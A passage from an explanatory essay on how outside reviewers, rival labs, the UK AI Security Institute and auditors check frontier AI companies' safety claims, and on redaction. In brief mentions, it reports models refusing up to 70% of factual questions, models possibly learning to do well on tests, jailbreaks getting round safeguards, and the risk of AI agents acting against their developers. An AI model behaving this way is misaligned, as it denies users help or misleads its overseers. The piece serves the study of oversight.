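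Anthropic's statement was literally consistent with its best estimate, so its wording was more misleading than false. The wording still mattered because a large enough acceleration counts as an early warning under Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

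On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A company about to sell shares to the public also has strong legal reasons to be careful about what it discloses.

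This review is better evidence than the larger assessment that outside review catches errors, because the problem was specific and an ordinary reader could not have found it. METR noticed it because it had both versions. Unlike Woodruff at Livermore, METR could also publish its objection. Anthropic deserves some credit for supplying the document that METR used to criticise it.

However, the correction was slow, coming about twelve weeks after the risk report. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its earlier pace, its models improved as much in that time as they once would have in nearly six months. A reviewer who checked the wording before publication could have prevented the problem.

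### Rivals, government testers and auditors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards switched off, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which too readily helped with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules. But in tests of factual accuracy, those models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided mistakes but made them much less useful.

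A rival has the expertise to design hard tests and an incentive to find faults. It also has an incentive to exaggerate them, so Anthropic's favourable verdict on OpenAI's o3 is more persuasive than its criticisms. The two companies tested only each other's released models, so neither had to reveal much. Outsiders could repeat much of the testing, though not with the safeguards switched off. Relations between the companies were also fragile. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

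The British government's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had examined were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It identified the models only by colour, so the public could not tell which companies had developed them. That November, the institute and its American counterpart named the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that testers could routinely get round the safeguards they tested.

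The institute can also work more privately. In 2025 OpenAI gave it confidential details of the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and let it test versions with some of the protections turned off. OpenAI later said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its defences against biological misuse, and that the company had made changes in response. This is good evidence that the review caught errors, although most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI. Keeping the details private was reasonable, at least until the company had fixed the weaknesses.

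The newest arrangement has not yet produced any findings. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what to measure the companies against.

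| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic invites METR | The companies chose each other | The government runs it, but the company must agree to give access | Each company hires its own |
| What may the reviewer see? | Internal data and staff, though Anthropic can refuse requests | Released models with some safeguards off | Varies, and can include unreleased models and details of safeguards | Probably depends on the contract |
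| Who controls publication? | METR writes the report and Anthropic may redact it | Each company published its own results | The institute publishes selected results, and companies publish others | Probably depends on the contract |
| Can disagreement reach the public? | Yes, but perhaps without the evidence | Yes, and each criticised the other's models | Yes, though sometimes without the company's name | Unknown |

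### Goodwill, scope and numbers

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent, and a reviewer who wants to return has a reason to avoid offending it. METR has openly acknowledged this. In early 2026 it examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. METR also set a high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims.

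Those concessions secured access to four competing companies, which may well have been more valuable than the missing claims. But readers should assume that such a report makes the company look slightly better than a report with no conditions would. The experience with Anthropic is more encouraging. METR publicly criticised the company's February report, and three months later the company gave it access to much more. This doesn't show that other companies would react the same way. Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher who had been METR's contact there cannot have helped with that, whatever the reason for it.

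METR seems to have less trouble getting money than getting access. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it reviews. An auditor paid by the company it reviews is in a weaker position, because the company can replace it with a more agreeable one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed legal standards, and AI auditors do not yet have comparable ones.

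Reviewers also tend to answer narrow questions. METR's November assessment is strongest on tasks with clear answers, and its review of the August report covered a single section. Cotra objects to the current enthusiasm for auditing on a more basic ground: the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has settled how to measure that risk, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. She would prefer outside investigators to think of ways things might go wrong and look for evidence, as scientists do, instead of working through a company's own checklist. For instance, an auditor who confirmed that Anthropic had followed its February survey plan would have missed METR's objection that the survey could not support the conclusion.

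Also, very few people can do this work. METR used the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. At that rate, studying the same question at all six companies at once would take fifteen people, and far more if they also had to cover security, biological misuse and the models' own goals. Most people who know how a leading AI company works learned it by working at one, and many presumably still own shares in it, which would rule them out under Anthropic's test of independence. Kokotajlo's proposal for ten thousand outside researchers is a long way off, though supervised testing of models requires less inside knowledge than reviewing a company's research.

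### Why companies redact

Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying that the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

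The argument for redaction is stronger for evidence of faster AI research than for most subjects. Good evidence that a company has sped up its research is likely to include how it did so, and a reader who worries about AI advancing too quickly should not want every competitor to learn the method. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was merely valuable. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing details in private. Heavy redaction of safety methods would therefore do more harm than heavy redaction of training methods.

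Confidential material can also leak through outside reviewers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is an attractive target, so a company has good reason to limit what the evaluator can take away, even if it trusts the evaluator's staff.

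Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the full evidence to people the company had not chosen. But most members of Congress would need expert help to judge it, and each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak. A more modest check would be for a second evaluator with the same access as METR to read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion, much as Los Alamos scientists checked Livermore's X-ray laser data without releasing them.
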